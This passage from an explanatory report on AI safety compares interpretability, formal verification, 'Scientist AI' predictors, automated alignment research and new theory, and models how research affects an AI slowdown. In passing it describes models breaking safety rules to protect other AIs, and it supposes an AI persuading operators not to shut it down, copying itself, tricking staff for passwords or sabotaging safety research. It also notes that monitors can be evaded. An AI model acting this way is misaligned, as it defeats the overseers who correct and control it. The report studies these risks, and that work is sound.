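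Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis, but he isn't alone. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, and that making a model get one fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. If a single fact is spread across that many neurons, a plan to deceive someone probably is too, and a researcher could know what every neuron does without seeing the plan.

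Partial understanding of a model can still reveal that a safeguard doesn't work. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap examined methods meant to make a model forget dangerous knowledge about hacking. Most seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. This is a serious weakness in open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one can try to recover the knowledge.

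Interpretability tools barely reduce a model's performance, at least when used for spot checks, and companies already use them. But a tool that works on this year's models may not work on next year's, because those models could represent concepts that people have no words for.

### Proving that a system is safe

In *Engineering the future*, from Keep The Future Human, Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute proposes that people build "Tool AI" instead of systems that combine high autonomy, generality and capability. If a tool acts by itself, its makers would have to provide a guarantee, which Aguirre defines as a numerical probability that something will happen and a reason to believe that number. Engineers in other dangerous industries already provide such guarantees.

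The most ambitious kind of guarantee is a mathematical proof. In formal verification, someone writes a property in a precise language, such as that a human can always shut the program down, and a computer checks a proof that the program has that property. Max Tegmark, Yoshua Bengio and others have explored this idea for AI. When Aguirre wrote, formal verification worked only for quite short programs and simple properties, but he expected AI to make much longer proofs possible.

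In 2026, teams of AI agents wrote computer-checkable versions of some of the longest human proofs in mathematics.

Engineers have formally verified little of the world's software because the proofs took so much skilled labour, but the amount needed is falling fast. Proofs also work unusually well under conditions where other methods fail. If its assumptions are true, a proof holds however capable the system is, and anyone can run the checker without trusting the AI that wrote the proof.

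The hard part is deciding what to prove. Fermat's Last Theorem took more than 350 years to prove, but it fits on one line: no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is a whole number greater than 2. Nobody has written a comparable line for "this AI will not harm people", which would need a definition of harm and a description of everything the AI might affect. Proving a narrower property would still leave ways for the AI to cause harm. For example, engineers might prove that a data centre's chips always stop within a second of receiving a shutdown signal, but the AI could still talk the operators out of sending the signal, or copy itself to another data centre first.

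More powerful proof software also can't prove something false. Developers train neural networks to score well, and if a network sometimes disobeys, no one can prove that it always obeys. Aguirre accepts that strong guarantees might require "quite different AI architectures". Those would have to compete with neural networks, which have had years of investment and have chips designed for them.

Verification could help sooner with ordinary software. Aguirre wants a national effort in which AI tools rewrite existing programs so that people can verify their security. If Hugging Face's systems had been built that way, OpenAI's agents might have found it harder to break in. Companies could rewrite their programs one at a time, without making their AI models any less capable. This would protect people from dangerous AI more than it would make AI itself safe, and an agent could still trick an employee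 into giving it a password.

### An AI that only predicts

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, traces the danger to how companies train their models. A model that learns to continue human writing may pick up human drives such as self-preservation, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then rewards it for its effect on the people who rate its answers. *AI Safety* (2026) suggests that such imitation could explain why some models have broken safety rules to protect other AIs, even though this didn't help achieve the user's goal.

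In 2025, Bengio proposed an alternative called "Scientist AI", which estimates how likely things are without trying to bring any of them about. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives a formal argument that it would be safe.

In their design, software first rewrites the training data to separate facts from things people said. A website's statement that a drug is safe becomes a record that the website made that claim on a particular date. Text in which someone begs to stay alive becomes a record that someone begged, so the system has no reason to learn to beg. Measurements, completed computations and proofs can be recorded as facts.

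A network called the Predictor then learns to estimate the probability of any statement, given this evidence. It treats "the drug is safe" as a hidden fact that might explain why many people say so. For harder questions, a component called the Explainer generates intermediate statements and the Predictor rates each one, producing an argument people can read.

Finally, ordinary code determines how the system uses a prediction. A guardrail blocks any answer or action that would raise the odds of harm too much compared with staying silent. It measures the increase in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds. If a harm has a 1% chance without the answer and a 2% chance with it, the log-odds rise by about 0.7, and the system withholds the answer if its limit is lower.

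Training never rewards the Predictor for what happens after people act on its predictions. Otherwise, it could learn to make its forecasts come true.

Bengio and colleagues prove that the probability of training a dangerous Predictor is at most *C* × *R*. *R* is the largest share of dangerous Predictors at any level of error among randomly initialised Predictors, and *C* is the most that training can multiply this share. They think *R* is tiny because a serious catastrophe would require the Predictor to understate the danger repeatedly and in a coordinated way. For example, if a random Predictor has a one-in-ten chance of understating each of 20 dangers, and the errors are independent, it has a 10⁻²⁰ chance of understating all 20. Even if training made such Predictors a billion times more common, the probability would be 10⁻¹¹.

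The errors might not be independent, though. One blind spot, say about a class of viruses, could affect all 20 answers, and *R* would then be closer to one in ten. The bound is also reassuring only if *C* is small. Bengio and colleagues argue that *C* is small because nothing in training should favour dangerous Predictors, but they support this with a plausibility argument rather than a measurement.

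The guarantee does not cover deliberate misuse, honest mistakes from too little data, or the safety of agents that people build on top of the Predictor. The paper also specifies what the software that rewrites the training data must achieve, but does not give a complete algorithm for it. The theorem therefore supports a design but provides little evidence of how a finished system would perform against the leading models. In early 2026, Lawrence Chan listed non-agentic AI scientists in *Have we already lost?* among the research programmes that had not produced major results.

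Customers mostly want AI that does the work for them, so Barnett and colleagues expect agents to beat tools. A Predictor could avoid competing with agents by supervising someone else's. In an example from *AI Safety*, an agent proposes to install a software patch, and the Predictor forecasts the consequences before the patch is installed. Companies would be much more willing to add such a supervisor than to give up their agents. But the supervisor would have to understand the patch about as well as the agent that wrote it, and the theorem covers only the supervisor.

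### Having AI do the alignment research

Richard Ngo writes in *What just happened?* that Anthropic has pushed hard over the past year to automate alignment research, which Jan Leike has advocated for many years. The case for automating it is that there are few human alignment researchers and AI already speeds up work on capabilities, so safety will fall further behind if only humans work on it. Thousands of copies of a good AI researcher might do years of safety work in months.

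Some of this already works. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that AI agents could sometimes work out what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model without seeing its training data. But people knew the right answer in advance in that experiment, which they won't when they ask whether a new kind of AI is safe.

Ngo objects that making models better at alignment research is extremely similar to making them better at capabilities research. He can easily imagine that people working on this a few years earlier would have invented reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before answering. Defenders of the work talk about situations where the two skills diverge, but Ngo expects the work to speed up recursive self-improvement much more than they think.

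In the earlier example, safety researchers had 12 months and finished one unit of work a month. If AI doubles the speed of both safety and capabilities research, they work twice as fast for half as long and still finish 12 units. If it triples the speed of safety research and doubles that of capabilities research, they finish 18. If it doubles the speed of safety research and triples that of capabilities research, they finish only eight.

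The last case is quite likely, because a capabilities researcher can often measure success with a test score, while people have to judge whether an alignment idea will work on future models. If human judgment takes up half the time in a safety project, an AI that does the other half ten times faster makes the whole project only about 1.8 times faster. Companies could train AI to do the judging too, but Ngo expects this to produce valuable training data for current models without letting anyone reliably supervise much more capable ones. If the AIs doing the research are misaligned, they could also make their successors misaligned.

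However, companies are automating capabilities research whatever alignment researchers do. If AI doubles the speed of capabilities research and only humans work on safety, the researchers in the example finish just six units. Automating alignment research is therefore a good idea if capabilities research will speed up anyway, but a bad one if it causes the speedup. At the end of 2026, AI already writes most of the leading companies' code, which makes it hard to argue for leaving safety research to humans. But AI's role in coding doesn't resolve Ngo's worry about the work that makes the next model a better researcher.

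### The case for new theory

Agent foundations is the theoretical study of what it means for something to have beliefs and pursue goals. Ngo thinks both MIRI and Paul Christiano treated an understanding of intelligence as useful mainly for building a safe AI from scratch. He thinks researchers could also use the theory to align neural networks that companies build, as they do now, without understanding intelligence.

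A theory could give researchers reason to expect a method to work on systems nobody has built yet, which tests can't do. Engineers can design a bridge longer than any in existence because they understand how loads behave. AI researchers have no equivalent understanding, and they disagree about basic things, as in the argument over neurons.

*Slouching Towards Interpretability* (CarolusRenniusVitellius, 2026), a pseudonymous essay, gives another example. It began with the idea that circuits, groups of neurons that do a job together, compete to survive training much as animals do in nature. The writer came to think that this idea skips the difficult part, because researchers don't have a clear account of what a circuit is. If they can't say where one circuit ends and another begins, they will struggle to prove that a network contains no circuit for deception.

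Nobody can say when researchers will develop a good theory of intelligence. Chan also lists singular learning theory, a mathematical approach to studying how neural networks learn, among the research programmes that have not had a major success. A good theory of intelligence would probably also help people build more capable AI.

### No candidate meets all four conditions

The table gives rough judgments for December 2026.

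| Candidate | Works on more capable systems | Outsiders can check it | Cost in performance | Adoption in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Uncertain, as models reason more internally | Partly | Low | Already in use |
| Formal verification | Yes, for properties people can state | Yes | Low for ordinary software, unknown for AI | Plausible for software, doubtful for AI |
| Scientist AI | In theory, if its assumptions hold | The proof, but not yet all the assumptions | Probably high as a replacement for agents, lower as a guardrail | Doubtful without a competitive system |
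| Automated alignment research | Unknown | Difficult, because people must judge the results | None, and it may speed up capabilities | Under way |
| New theory | Possibly its main advantage | Yes, if it yields proofs or clear predictions | Unknown | No date in sight |

Developers have adopted the methods that fit the AI they already sell. To use the methods with the strongest case for working on superhuman systems, they would have to build a different kind of AI or answer questions that nobody yet knows how to state. Combining methods may work better than using any one alone. Developers could use verified software to limit what an agent can reach, a Predictor to evaluate its actions, and interpretability tools to check for hidden reasoning. But a capable agent might find a gap that all three share.

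### How breakthroughs and slowdowns affect each other

A slowdown makes a timely breakthrough more likely. Suppose researchers have a 10% chance of making one each year, and developers then need a year to adopt it. If dangerous AI is two years away, only a breakthrough in the first year would come in time, so the chance is 10%. If a slowdown stretches the two years to four, researchers have three years to make the breakthrough, and the chance rises to 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. The chance nearly triples when the time doubles because adoption still takes only one year.

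A partial breakthrough could undermine a slowdown. In the earlier game between two countries, a joint pause can be stable when a catastrophe would lower each country's payoff by 60, and it gives each country 6. Suppose a new safety method halves the risk from racing, to 5% if one country races and 7.5% if both do. A country whose rival pauses then gets 10 − 0.05 × 60 = 7 by racing, more than the 6 it gets by pausing. Racing is also better if the rival races, so both race and each gets 0.5. If they were already racing, this is an improvement on the −4 each got before. If they had been pausing, each drops from 6 to 0.5, even though the method makes racing safer.

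A capabilities breakthrough can undo a slowdown more directly. If the same research could be done with a tenth of the compute, a company limited to 15% of its chips could do more research than it can today with all of them. Such a breakthrough could also make existing safeguards ineffective. For example, monitors that read a model's written reasoning would be nearly useless on a new design that did all its reasoning in activations.

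Research can also change policy by showing that a danger is real, even if nobody knows how to remove it. The Hugging Face incident helped persuade Dario Amodei to call for a slower pace, although it solved nothing in alignment. Clearer evidence, such as proof that a model had deliberately sabotaged safety research its developers assigned to it, might persuade governments too. If it convinced both countries in the game that they would lose 100 instead of 60 in a catastrophe, each would pause regardless of what the other did.

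Such a demonstration would have to convince people who suspect the companies of exaggerating. President Trump would have little reason to trust a translation of Claude's activations that only Anthropic could check. Embedded evaluators could repeat the experiment inside the company, and the Chinese government would presumably want to repeat it on Chinese models. They might find less danger than they expected, and the pressure to slow down would then fade, as it did with recombinant DNA.
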